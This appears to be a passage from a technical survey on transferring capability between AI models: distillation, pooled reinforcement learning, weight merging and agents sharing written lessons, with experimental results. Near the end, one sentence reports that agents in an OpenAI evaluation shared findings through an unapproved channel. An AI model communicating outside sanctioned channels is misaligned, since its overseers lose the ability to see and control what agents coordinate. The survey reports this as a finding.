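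Li, Zuo and colleagues found evidence for the condition about new knowledge using a 1.5-billion-weight student that DeepSeek had trained on text from its R1 model. The student learned nothing from a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had made in the same way, although the larger model was much better at mathematics. It did learn from a model of its own size that had gone through further reinforcement learning, and closed more than 80% of the gap. The researchers then reversed the roles, training the model with further reinforcement learning on its own earlier version, and it lost everything the reinforcement learning had added. It fell to about the same level when the 7-billion-weight model was the teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student had at the start. On-policy distillation makes a student work more like its teacher, whether or not that improves the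 student's scores.

Nobody can measure in advance whether a teacher offers "something new", however. Li, Zuo and colleagues infer it from how the teacher was trained and whether the teaching worked. The unsuccessful teacher's average scores separated right attempts from wrong ones about as well as the successful teacher's did. The researchers suspect that it failed because its corrections at different tokens partly cancelled out, but they did not test this.

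Incompatibility is easier to fix. When the student first trained on 200,000 teacher-written answers, on-policy distillation started with a higher overlap and ended with better scores. Qwen and Thinking Machines also began with teacher-written text, which may be why their larger teachers worked. Using the kinds of problems the teacher trained on also helps, but too many of them make the student's answers less varied.

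Long attempts are a more serious difficulty, especially for agents. Li, Zuo and colleagues had the teacher take over from the student partway through an attempt. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but 2 points higher after 16,000. By then the student's text was so different from anything the teacher would write that the teacher's guidance was of little use. Training worked best with attempts of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 to 15,000. An agent that works on a codebase for hours produces far more text than that.

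### What carries over to other tasks

Most of these experiments test the student on problems like those in its training. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, August 2026) examined how far the learning spreads, and found that the choice of training problems hardly matters within mathematics. Students did equally well after training on 25,000 problems that the teacher always solved and on 25,000 that it never solved. Thinking Machines had earlier trained a student on 5,120 attempts at one calculus problem, and it roughly matched its teacher's AIME score. The student seems to be learning how the teacher reasons, which shows in the teacher's feedback on almost any attempt. Learning answers would not explain either result.

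How far this spreads depends on whether the student and teacher descend from the same base model. A student that shared a base model with its teacher practised only on English mathematics problems, yet came close to the teacher's level in Chinese mathematics, longer chains of problems and even programming. With a teacher descended from a different base model, it improved mainly on the kind of problem it had practised. One student learned much more from a teacher with 7 billion weights that shared its base model than from an unrelated one with 14 billion that was clearly better at mathematics.

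This broad influence is a problem for MOPD because a specialist affects skills outside its own domain. Li, Kong and colleagues combined an unrelated mathematics teacher with a same-origin teacher for science and instruction following, which was also strong at mathematics. As they increased the share of mathematics problems, the student got worse at mathematics, because it trained less with the teacher that actually influenced it. Unwanted habits may spread across domains in the same way, as a later section discusses. The experiments used only two teachers at a time and students of at most 14 billion weights, so a large company's mixture of many specialists may behave differently.

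In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that distillation can cause a loss of ability that the usual tests don't detect. They trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on sets of mathematics problems and distilled each one back into the original model. On the easier tests, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On harder competition problems, they scored 8.6 percentage points below the original model. The specialists had dropped by 11.4 points, so the students had inherited most of the loss. With a stronger teacher, Qwen3-32B, the students matched the teacher almost perfectly on the easier tests but still fell 3 points below their starting level on the hard ones. This fits the finding of Li, Kong and colleagues that a teacher of different origin changes the student mainly on the problems the student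 practises.

Skills that students had learned separately did not always combine. One student improved at programming and at reading long documents, but its score on programming questions about long documents stayed at 44%, while its two teachers scored 50% and 58%.

When Wang and colleagues kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher but replaced a tenth of the simple problems with a broader set, the student beat its starting level on all five mathematics tests. The main results are for one size of student, and the losses did not shrink in a smaller trial with a model of 235 billion weights. A developer that tests a distilled model only on familiar benchmarks could easily mistake copying the easy part of a capability for copying all of it.

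### Students that pass their teachers

Student models have already made small gains over their teachers. In the MiMo-V2-Flash results, the combined model beat its specialist teachers on several tests. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set out to produce such gains deliberately in *Learning beyond Teacher*. Without them, distillation would do little more than lower the cost of existing capabilities.

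Their method compares the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before training. The difference between the two shows the direction in which the teacher's training moved it, and the student continues a little further in that direction. For each possible answer, the student aims for

ln(teacher) + (λ − 1) × [ln(teacher) − ln(reference)]

where "teacher" and "reference" are the probabilities the two models give the answer. With λ equal to 1, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. Applied to the single word from the opening example, with the untrained student as the reference, a λ of 1.25 gives targets of about 74% for "UTC", 16% for "local" and 10% for "text". The teacher's training raised "UTC" from 50% to 70%, so the student goes slightly beyond 70%.

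Yang, Liu and colleagues started from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights that averaged 15.4% on four mathematics competitions. Reinforcement learning turned it into a teacher that averaged 46.0%. Ordinary distillation back into the starting model gave 46.5%, and the extrapolating version gave 48.0% after 50 steps. To check whether the teacher had stopped training too early, they gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score to only 46.9%. In programming, the student scored 62.1% and its teacher 61.2%. A single student trained from both teachers also outscored each one in that teacher's field.

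These gains are small, and they don't keep growing as λ rises. At a λ of 1.5, training could become unstable and scores fell, probably because the student began to exaggerate accidental differences between the teacher and the reference. Extrapolation also helped students learn from a much larger teacher, but they remained far behind it. With a 30-billion-weight teacher that averaged 59.7%, it raised a 4-billion-weight student from 42.6% to 45.3% and a 1.7-billion-weight student from 23.1% to 25.4%.

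A small student model can outperform a larger teacher on a narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a teacher with 8 billion weights scored 64.5% on puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth, and a student with 0.6 billion weights scored higher. Ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training on the same puzzles and never reached the teacher's level.

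For frontier developers, the results with teachers and students of the same size matter most, because the developer of the best model has no larger teacher to use. These results suggest that it could gain slightly more by distilling its own specialist models than by training them for longer. But a gain of two points on a mathematics test is only a small acceleration unless it repeats when the student becomes the next teacher, a question covered in a later section.

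### Starting new agents from old ones

Gradually reducing the teacher's influence can also let a student surpass it. In 2018 Simon Schmitt and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a method called kickstarting for agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated three-dimensional worlds. The new agent chooses its own actions and earns rewards from the environment. It also gets a training signal for matching the teacher's action probabilities in the situations it reaches, much as in on-policy distillation today. This signal can weaken as the agent improves, until the agent learns only from the rewards and is no longer limited to the teacher's level.

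On a set of 30 tasks, an agent with several specialist teachers matched one trained from scratch in almost ten times fewer steps, and its final performance was 42% higher. The step count excludes the specialists' own training. Schmitt and colleagues were mainly interested in research speed, since researchers testing a new agent design don't have to wait for it to relearn what an older agent already knew.

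In 2022, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues made this into a general proposal, which they called reincarnating reinforcement learning. Researchers usually trained every new agent from scratch, which only well-funded groups could afford on hard problems. Agarwal's group proposed making earlier agents and their stored experience the normal starting point. In a test on ten Atari games, they used an old agent to start a new one with a more modern network and learning method. After 50 million frames of play, the new agent came close to the performance that the same design reached from scratch in 100 million. Agarwal later led one of the papers that brought on-policy distillation to language models.

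Thinking Machines has since used an earlier version of a model as a teacher to restore an ability that further training had weakened. The company trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and ordinary chat, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. It then trained the resulting model with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, using general chat prompts unrelated to the documents. The score for following instructions recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

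## Agents that pool raw experience and weight updates during training

Distillation needs a teacher that has already learned the skill. When there isn't one, developers can run many copies of an unfinished agent and train a single set of weights on all the copies' experience. A thousand copies of the time-zone agent can attempt a thousand repairs at once, and every copy then receives the updated weights. This can make a training run much shorter, but it doesn't reduce the total experience the agent needs, and beyond a certain number of copies, adding more hardly saves any further time.

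### Many actors and one learner

In the usual system, copies of the agent, called actors, attempt tasks and put their trajectories in a shared queue or store. A learner program takes batches of trajectories from it, updates the weights and sends the new weights back to the actors. Researchers developed this design for games and simulated worlds, notably in IMPALA (2018). In the earlier A3C (2016), each worker calculated its own weight changes and applied them directly to a shared set of weights. SEED RL (2020) kept the central learner but ran the policy there too, so its actors only sent in observations and received actions. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei report in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) that OpenAI was training an agent for the team game Dota 2 on tens of thousands of parallel games, with over a million time steps in each update.

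Developers of language-model agents now use the same design, but their agents' attempts vary widely in length. One repair might take five minutes and another three hours. In synchronous training, the learner waits for every attempt in the batch, so workers that finish early sit idle. *WAR* (2026) tries to reduce this idle time. In asynchronous training, the learner starts as soon as enough attempts have finished, but some of those attempts come from a policy that is several updates old.

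Recent systems handle these stale trajectories in different ways. *MintAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate screens, stops handing out tasks, lets the model finish its current requests, and then sends out the new weights. In *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026), new weights arrive while attempts are still running, so an attempt may start under one version of the policy and finish under another. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) labels each trajectory with the version that produced it and limits how far the actors can run ahead of the learner.

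*DORA* (2026) keeps several versions of the policy running at once so that it doesn't have to discard the longest attempts, which are often the most valuable. It trained up to 2.12 times as fast as a synchronous system, and the model learned equally well. Its developers used it on thousands of chips to train a model with about 500 billion weights. The speedup comes from keeping the chips busy, and the agent still needs as many attempts as before.

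### Learning from an agent with a different policy

A stale trajectory contains actions that the current policy would have chosen more or less often. Suppose an old version of the agent begins 80% of repairs by writing a test, and the current version only 20%. This action then appears four times as often in the old trajectories as it would in new ones. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying the action's effect on training by the current policy's probability divided by the old one's, here 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. The correction becomes unreliable when the policies differ greatly. If the old version chose an action 1% of the time and the new one chooses it 50% of the time, the weight is 50, and a single lucky trajectory can dominate the update.

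The same correction lets agents with separate policies learn from each other. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020), each agent i adjusts its policy πᵢ to minimise

−Aᵢ ln πᵢ(aᵢ) − λ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ ln πᵢ(aₖ), with wₖ = πᵢ(aₖ)/πₖ(aₖ)

The first term covers the agent's own action aᵢ, and the sum covers the actions of every other agent k. A measures how much better an action turned out than agent i expected, and wₖ is the importance weight. λ controls how much other agents' experience counts, and the researchers set it to 1, the same as the agent's own. Training therefore makes an action more likely if it worked well, whichever agent tried it.

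Christianos and colleagues tested experience sharing on simulated warehouse robots, which earn a reward only when they deliver a requested shelf. In a warehouse of 10 by 20 squares, four robots that shared experience made 24.0 deliveries per episode. Four that learned separately made 13.8, and four that used one common policy made 9.5, probably because identical robots cannot divide up the work. With sharing, scores began to rise after roughly 1/N of the time steps needed without it, where N is the number of agents. The extra computation usually took under 4% of running time.

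Sharing made no clear difference on an easy food-collecting task. Agents that shared experience also failed to learn to win a simplified StarCraft battle and mostly learned to run away. In the successful cases, the agents' policies stayed similar, with most importance weights between 0.5 and 1.5.

In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models side by side on mathematics. When each model also learned from all of the other's attempts, the stronger one sometimes improved, but the weaker one did worse and average accuracy fell. Sharing worked better when a model received the other's correct solution only for problems it had failed on every attempt. Both models then reached the final accuracy of separate training noticeably sooner.

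### Hinton's argument about bandwidth

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts pooling weight updates with teaching. A person, or a computer whose knowledge depends on the quirks of its own hardware, can pass on knowledge only by getting a student to imitate its outputs, which is slow. Thousands of identical digital agents can each study different data and then average their weight changes, so that each gains from what all of them studied. Hinton gives this as the reason models such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

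A weight update has far more capacity than a sentence. A sentence of 20 tokens, each chosen from a list of 150,000, can carry at most about 340 bits. An update to 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits per weight, takes up 128 billion bits.

Most of those bits are not useful knowledge, however. Each copy calculates a gradient, the direction to change the weights to reduce its error, from a limited sample of data, which makes much of the gradient random noise. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning. Their measurements imply that the squared length of the noise in each update was 60 to 2,000 times that of the useful part. Averaging across copies helps because the noise partly cancels out.

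Hinton's method requires copies that have the same architecture and compatible starting weights, as in the merging described in the first section, and that synchronise often. If identical copies each calculate one gradient and average the results, they get exactly the gradient that one copy would get from all of their data. The average is only an approximation if they train separately for longer, because each copy's steps then depend on its own earlier steps.

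Developers already meet these conditions when they spread an ordinary training run over many chips. Current models already have the advantage Hinton describes, so it is not an additional reason to expect faster progress. Pooling the experience of copies that customers are already using would be newer, and a later section covers the argument that this could cause rapid progress.

### Synchronising less often

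Averaging after every step requires very fast connections between chips. DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic. Each of M groups of chips starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for H steps. The system then averages how far the groups have moved:

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

Here θ_old is the shared starting point and θ_m is where group m ended up. The system treats Δ as a single large gradient and adds momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This works much better than plain averaging. With H = 100, the groups exchange a hundredth as much data. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adjusts H during training, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the groups mix their weights without making them exactly equal.

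In the original DiLoCo, one broken chip can still delay every group. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) merges one piece of the model at a time, as soon as a minimum number of groups have sent their updates. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. Its models were about as good as conventionally trained ones.

The developers also simulated training runs in which each chip failed once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, one would fail every 13 seconds. A conventional system that can drop failed chips would spend 40% of its capacity on useful work, while a system split into 16 separate groups would spend 86%. With 150,000 chips, the figures are 88% and 99%. These methods make very large training runs more practical, but they don't make the model learn more from each example.

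### Merging agents that trained apart

Agents' weights can also be merged after training, which is useful when separate teams train agents in different environments. UI-TARS-2, an agent that operates computers, combines the weights of specialist agents that were trained separately with reinforcement learning.

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines why simple averaging weakens such specialists. It compares three agents trained from the same 7-billion-weight model. Training changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-use agent and 54.3% in the long-memory agent. If training changed a weight in only one agent, averaging the three agents shrinks that change to a third of its size. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution.

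This may be why plain averaging kept only about a third of the specialists' gains in Ma and colleagues' experiment, while adding up the weight changes kept most of the gains. The match with one third could be partly a coincidence, since skill doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the change in weights.

Interference differs from dilution in that it occurs when two skills require opposite changes to the same weight. Yuan and colleagues found almost no interference from changes that only one agent had made. Their method therefore keeps those changes at full strength or slightly above, and averages only the weights that several agents changed. The merged model had the best score on 9 of 12 tests, sometimes beating the specialist in that field.

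Merging is rarely compared with training one agent on all the tasks. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) makes that comparison with an 8-billion-weight model on easy and medium tasks that involve several everyday apps. The performance of the merged and jointly trained agents was statistically indistinguishable. The specialists' weight changes pointed in almost unrelated directions, so there was little interference between them to remove.

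The test was small, though. All the trained agents solved between 12% and 16% of 168 tasks, and some differed by only one or two tasks. The merged agents were slightly behind on a score that gave credit for partial solutions. Two difficulty levels of one benchmark also have more in common than, say, programming and medicine. Where skills conflict, developers can use MOPD, described in the previous section, instead of merging weights.

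### Why more copies bring less and less speed

Averaging over more copies reduces the noise in each update, but even a perfect gradient shows only which way to move from the current weights. The agent has to take a step before it can find out where to go next. McCandlish and colleagues describe the consequences with a formula that fits most of their training runs well. If each update uses a batch of B examples, the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance is

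S = S_min(1 + B_c/B)

S_min is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch, and B_c is the critical batch size, the point at which training needs twice that minimum. The total number of examples is B × S, which works out as

E = E_min(1 + B/B_c)

where E_min is the fewest examples that could reach the same level. Suppose B_c equals the experience that 1,000 copies collect between updates:

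| Copies | Updates, as a multiple of S_min | Total experience, as a multiple of E_min |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1.001 |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.001 | 1,001 |

If every update takes the same time, going from one copy to 1,000 makes training about 500 times faster and uses twice as much experience. Going from 1,000 copies to a million only doubles the speed but uses 500 times as much experience. Pooling can therefore greatly shorten a development cycle while raising the cost of each model.

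McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from about 20 images for a simple image model to at least 10 million observations for Dota 2. The critical batch size tends to be larger for harder tasks, and it often grew at least tenfold during training. Many copies may therefore be wasteful early in training and useful later.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested different batch sizes for training language models on mathematics problems. Between 512 and 8,192 attempts per update, a 30-billion-weight model learned about the same amount from each attempt, provided the researchers also increased the size of its learning steps. At 16,384 attempts, this no longer held. On a fixed set of chips, the best larger batch cut training time by 29%, because chips generate text more efficiently when they work on many attempts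 at once.

Li, Quan and colleagues studied the common practice of making several updates from each batch. As they raised the learning rate tenfold, the critical batch size fell from about 9,000 attempts to 2,000. In both studies, the benefit of adding parallel attempts began to shrink once a batch held thousands of them. This limit may be higher for agent tasks, where attempts are longer and successes rarer.

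### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the number of updates, but each update can take longer with more copies, because there is more data to move and a greater chance that one attempt will be very slow. It also treats S_min as fixed, although a better training method or an easier sequence of tasks could lower it. Developers also don't have to use every copy for the same update. They could divide a million copies among many skills, then merge or distil the results.

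The formula is also a poor guide to rare experiences. Suppose a difficult repair succeeds once in a million attempts. If 1,000 copies each make one attempt per update, the first success would take about 1,000 updates on average. With a million copies, it would take one or two. Averaging doesn't help before the first success. GRPO, a common training method for language models, scores each attempt against others at the same problem, so the agent learns nothing from a group of identical failures.

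Measuring the critical batch size on skills the agent already has cannot show this advantage of a larger group. But when one attempt in a batch of a million succeeds, ordinary averaging gives it only a millionth of the weight. Liu, Ram and colleagues tested a rule that passes a verified success directly to models that failed, and rules like this may make better use of the success.

### Networks of agents that keep learning

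The copies described so far served one training run under one developer's control. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a looser arrangement called shared experience lifelong learning. Many independent agents, running on devices such as robots or spacecraft, would keep learning while they operate and exchange what they learn without a central authority. Each agent would need to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, combine its own experience with knowledge from others, and determine when to request or offer help.

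Agents can share raw data or trained weights. Raw data works with any model, but sending it takes a lot of bandwidth and can expose private information. Weights are more compact because the agent has already extracted the knowledge from the data, but the receiving agent usually needs the same architecture. Broadcasting every discovery spreads it quickly but may flood the network with information other agents already have. If agents instead ask only when they need something, they use less bandwidth but can miss useful knowledge.

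Some early systems share records of catastrophic actions so that other robots can avoid repeating one robot's accident. Such an accident is a rare experience in the sense above, and one record of it may be more useful than records of thousands of routine successes.

In a follow-up experiment, Nath, Peridis and colleagues gave 28 agents one navigation task each (*Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, 2025). All the agents had the same frozen network, and each learned a mask that switched off some of the network's connections. An agent could request masks from higher-scoring agents whose tasks looked similar, and learn to combine them with its own. Without sharing, the agents failed on an average of 18 of the 28 tasks, compared with 2 when they shared masks.

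The number of agents was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from sharing. Agents with easy tasks learned first, and their masks helped others with harder versions, where a reward could be as rare as eight in a billion. The researchers had built the tasks in four families of increasing difficulty, which suits this method. Independent agents in the real world may have much less in common, and the method requires an identical frozen network, which would exclude most agents from different developers.

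## Language-model agents sharing written lessons and tools

Agents don't need to run on the same neural network to share written lessons, so one developer's agent can use a note on the time-zone bug minutes after another developer's agent wrote it. A discovery could spread much faster this way than through distillation, as long as the note contains what the next agent needs and that agent finds it at the right time.

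### From an attempt to a lesson

A language model reads the record of an attempt and writes a short lesson about what worked or failed. A program stores the lesson with its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts about similar things have similar embeddings. When an agent gets a new task, the program computes the task's embedding and adds the few lessons with the closest embeddings to the agent's prompt.

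Longer instructions are usually called skills. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) defines a skill as a saved procedure, usually a text file, that an agent can reuse on a later task. A skill library is a set of skills that persists after the conversation resets. Skills can include scripts. For example, an agent could pass on a script that finds every place a codebase compares two time values, and the next agent would only have to run it.

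There is good evidence that such files can carry ability. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave coding assistants a body on a simulated island for 30 hours, without a task. The assistants' context was wiped every hour, so only their files carried over. They then generally beat newcomers at goals such as building a tall tower. Deleting the notes on one technique lowered performance on the task that required it.

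It is less certain that models write good skills. On the 87 tasks of *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. But *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, reports that models scored 1.3 points lower with skills they had written themselves than with no skills.

In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write skills from records of actual attempts and got better results. They tested 150 combinations of writer, user and type of task. The skills helped in 75% of the combinations and did harm in 25%, but they did harm in 47% of those involving simulated household tasks.

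The models that did best on the tasks did not always write the most useful skills. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on spreadsheet tasks without skills, 37.2%, and skills it wrote from its own attempts raised this by 4.3 points. When the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote skills from the same attempts, GPT-5.4 gained 14.7 points. This seems to conflict with the earlier result of Kim and colleagues, in which a model gained most from its own lessons. Perhaps a model gains most from lessons based on its own attempts, whichever model writes them. If so, lessons from other agents' attempts would tend to help less.

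### A shared pool for different agents

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai et al., 2026) describes a system that tries to overcome this disadvantage. Each agent keeps a local graph of its own lessons, and all agents contribute to a shared graph. Both kinds of graph link lessons with similar meanings. Each lesson is labelled as a success or failure and includes a record of how agents did when they had it in their prompts. A failure lesson describes the strategy that failed or the check that was missing, but not the wrong answer. Before adding a lesson to the shared graph, the system also removes the original task, the final answer and the full trajectory.

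Two agents may contribute nearly the same lesson, so the system has to decide when to merge lessons. It looks for existing lessons with the same label and a similar enough embedding. If it finds none, it adds the new lesson separately. If it finds one, it merges the two. If it finds several, it merges the new lesson with the closest match only when that match is clearly closer than the second closest, since a wrong merge could combine two different pieces of advice.

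When an agent gets a task, the system finds the shared lessons most similar to it and follows their links to related ones. It favours lessons that several agents contributed and lessons that worked for others. The score for how well a lesson worked is

(z + κu₀) / (n + κ)

where n is the number of times other agents had the lesson in their prompts and z is the number of those tasks they completed. (On tasks with partial credit, z is the sum of their scores.) u₀ is the score of an untested lesson, and κ sets how many uses that starting assumption is worth. In one of the experiments, u₀ was 0.5 and κ was 2. A lesson that other agents had used eight times, with six successes, would score (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.7.

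The system then combines the shared lessons with the agent's own. It replaces u₀ with the other agents' score, and n and z with the agent's own record. If the agent had used the same lesson twice and failed both times, the score would drop to (0 + 2 × 0.7)/(2 + 2), or 0.35. Other agents' results therefore matter most when the agent has little experience with a lesson. The highest-ranked lessons go into the prompt, and after the task the system updates each one's record and writes a new lesson.

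This scoring gives every lesson in the prompt the same credit, whether or not it helped, so a useless lesson that tends to come up on easy tasks will score well.

For the main tests, the researchers built the memories in advance and then froze them.

| Test | Model | No memory | Best other memory system | XferAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 301 research questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.2% | 47.5% | 52.2% |
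| GAIA, same questions | Qwen3-Next-80B | 27.6% | 28.9% | 29.6% |
| ALFWorld, 274 household tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 84.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| MBPP, 60 programming tasks | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |

XferAgent came first in every row, but by small margins. It beat the next-best system by one task on ALFWorld and two on MBPP. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with each of the five rival systems than with no memory. Irrelevant advice can apparently hurt a capable model more than good advice helps it.

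XferAgent also fell below the no-memory score, to 46.8%, when it had only its own agent's lessons. It reached 50.8% with only shared lessons. Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that local experience contributes more, but these figures suggest the opposite, since removing shared lessons lowered the score by 5.3 points and removing local ones lowered it by 1.3.

These differences are all weak evidence because the scores are noisy. In a separate test on 45 questions, accuracy moved by as much as 11 points when the researchers changed settings that turned out to have no effect on which lessons the agent received.

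Lessons also seem to transfer between agent frameworks, the programs that connect a language model to its tools. The researchers pooled lessons from agents that ran on two frameworks, SmolAgents and OWL, and tested one SmolAgents agent on 60 new questions. Its accuracy, averaged over three difficulty levels, was 40.4% with two contributors, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each contributor added lessons from 20 questions, so the improvement could come from more agents, more experience or both. The experiment also doesn't show how much the mixture of frameworks mattered.

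In another experiment, agents went through the same 165 questions three times, updating their memories as they went. The share of questions solved at least once rose from 56.4% to 67.9% and then 74.5%. Some of this rise would happen without memory, because an agent that gets a question right half the time has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. The no-memory agents scored 52.1%, but they got only one pass. The agents with memory also received feedback on their answers and could retrieve lessons from their own earlier attempts at the same question.

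### Sharing while the search is still going on

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) tests sharing against isolation more directly. Its agents improve by rewriting their own frameworks, including their tools, instructions and working methods, while the language model's weights stay the same. The comparison system follows the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), an earlier method in which each agent produces modified versions of itself and separate family lines never exchange anything.

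The group method keeps an archive of every working agent. In each round, it picks two parents using a score, which is each agent's performance multiplied by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the tasks an agent solves differ from those solved by the four most similar agents. Both parents receive a common file with the changes each has made to its own code, an attempt by each at a task it had failed, the logs, and the results. A language model proposes improvements from this file, and each parent produces one child. Children that run and can do basic coding join the archive. In the DGM version, one parent produces one child per round and receives only its own records.

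Weng and colleagues ran DGM for twice as many rounds, so each method produced 60 agents on SWE-bench Verified and 40 on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages.

| Best agent | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| With sharing | 71.0% | 88.3% |
| Without sharing (DGM) | 56.7% | 68.3% |
| Best human-designed framework | 71.8% | 52.0% |

Both methods switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the same point partway through the search. The switch probably explains part of the rise from the starting score of 20.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but shouldn't favour either method. The human-designed frameworks, OpenHands and Aider, ran on GPT-5, so the comparison in the last row is between different models as well as frameworks.

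The two SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks, the size of the two preliminary test stages combined, but no whole number out of the benchmark's 500. A score of 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The smaller set is meant to be about as hard, and sharing still scores higher if both are judged on 60 tasks, because the third-best agent from the sharing run scored 63.3%, or 38 tasks. On Polyglot, the scores match 53 and 41 tasks out of 60. These gaps are large, but the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, and a search like this depends heavily on luck.

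The explanation for the gap is fairly convincing. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove the improvements, of which the best agent from the sharing run had eight and the best DGM agent had five. DGM had also discovered the other four, but in family lines that died out or never led to the best agent. The best sharing agent drew on 17 earlier agents and the best DGM agent on nine. Sharing also sped up repairs. When the researchers deliberately broke an agent's framework, fixing it took an average of 1.4 rounds with a healthy partner and 5 rounds alone.

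Most of the transfer described so far lowers T, the resources needed to pass on an answer that somebody already has. Here, agents shared during the search and got a better result from the same number of attempts, so sharing lowered F, the resources needed to discover an answer. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000 with either method. The best agent's framework also beat the original one with every GPT and Claude model tested, so a developer could keep such tools when it moves to a new model generation.

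Two other systems also suggest that sharing helps, but with weaker controls. In *CORAL* (2026), four agents tried to make low-level code run faster. Attempts that built on another agent's work improved the result 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts. But agents presumably choose promising work to build on, which would raise the 17% figure even if sharing had no other benefit. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents tuned the training of a small language model and reduced its prediction error from 0.998 to 0.978 with sharing and 0.983 without. They also ran 71 experiments with sharing and 50 without.

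Sharing can also make a search less likely to succeed by leading all the agents to try the same thing. If each of ten independent agents has a 10% chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they copy each other so much that they act like three independent agents, it falls to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) found that agents that read each other's complete solutions converged within one round. It suggests sharing only scores, descriptions of methods or causes of failure instead, but does not test this.

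Agents also need a way to tell which partial results are worth building on. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where feedback is often incomplete, *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) found that two communicating agents did better than one agent, but no better than the best of two separate attempts. The group method of Weng and colleagues guards against both convergence and building on poor results, since it rewards novelty and tests every child. But it used groups of only two, so it is hard to say whether groups of a hundred would gain more or start to converge.

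Developers don't always decide what agents share. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation had shared findings through a channel nobody had approved.

### When other users' experience helps

Companies that give every employee an AI assistant could pool what the assistants learn. *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), introduces ShareMem, a system that shares procedures between assistants but keeps each user's preferences private. For example, one employee's assistant might contribute the advice "check which date format this user wants", and another employee's assistant would then look up the format its own user prefers.

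ShareMem's benefit depended mainly on what experience the receiving agent already had. The researchers divided the same recorded web-browsing tasks among 20 simulated users in three different ways. They compared ShareMem with a version in which each agent had only its own user's experience.

| Test tasks on websites the user's agent already had experience of | Gain from sharing, in points |
|---|---|
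| 0% | 4.10 |
| 50% | 1.30 |
| 99% | −0.13 |

Sharing therefore helped only where agents had gaps in their own experience, so it is most useful for new agents and unfamiliar tasks. This also suggests that the benefit of a shared pool will level off as each agent gains experience, unless the agents keep meeting new kinds of work. Two other tests, of personal assistance and coding, showed average gains of 0.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the model.

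Larger pools of lessons did not give better results. In the coding test, ShareMem replaced or removed old lessons as it went, while a simpler version only added new ones.

| Set of dialogues | Lessons, edited pool | Score | Lessons, add-only pool | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 69.3 | 462 | 62.7 |
| B | 17 | 66.9 | 467 | 65.7 |
| C | 1 | 71.7 | 493 | 68.6 |

The highest-scoring pool held one shared lesson, though the agents also had their own lessons and their users' coding rules. The prompt had room for only five lessons, and the large pools were full of near-duplicates competing for those places. The add-only version also wrote new lessons without checking the existing ones, so pool size was not the only difference.

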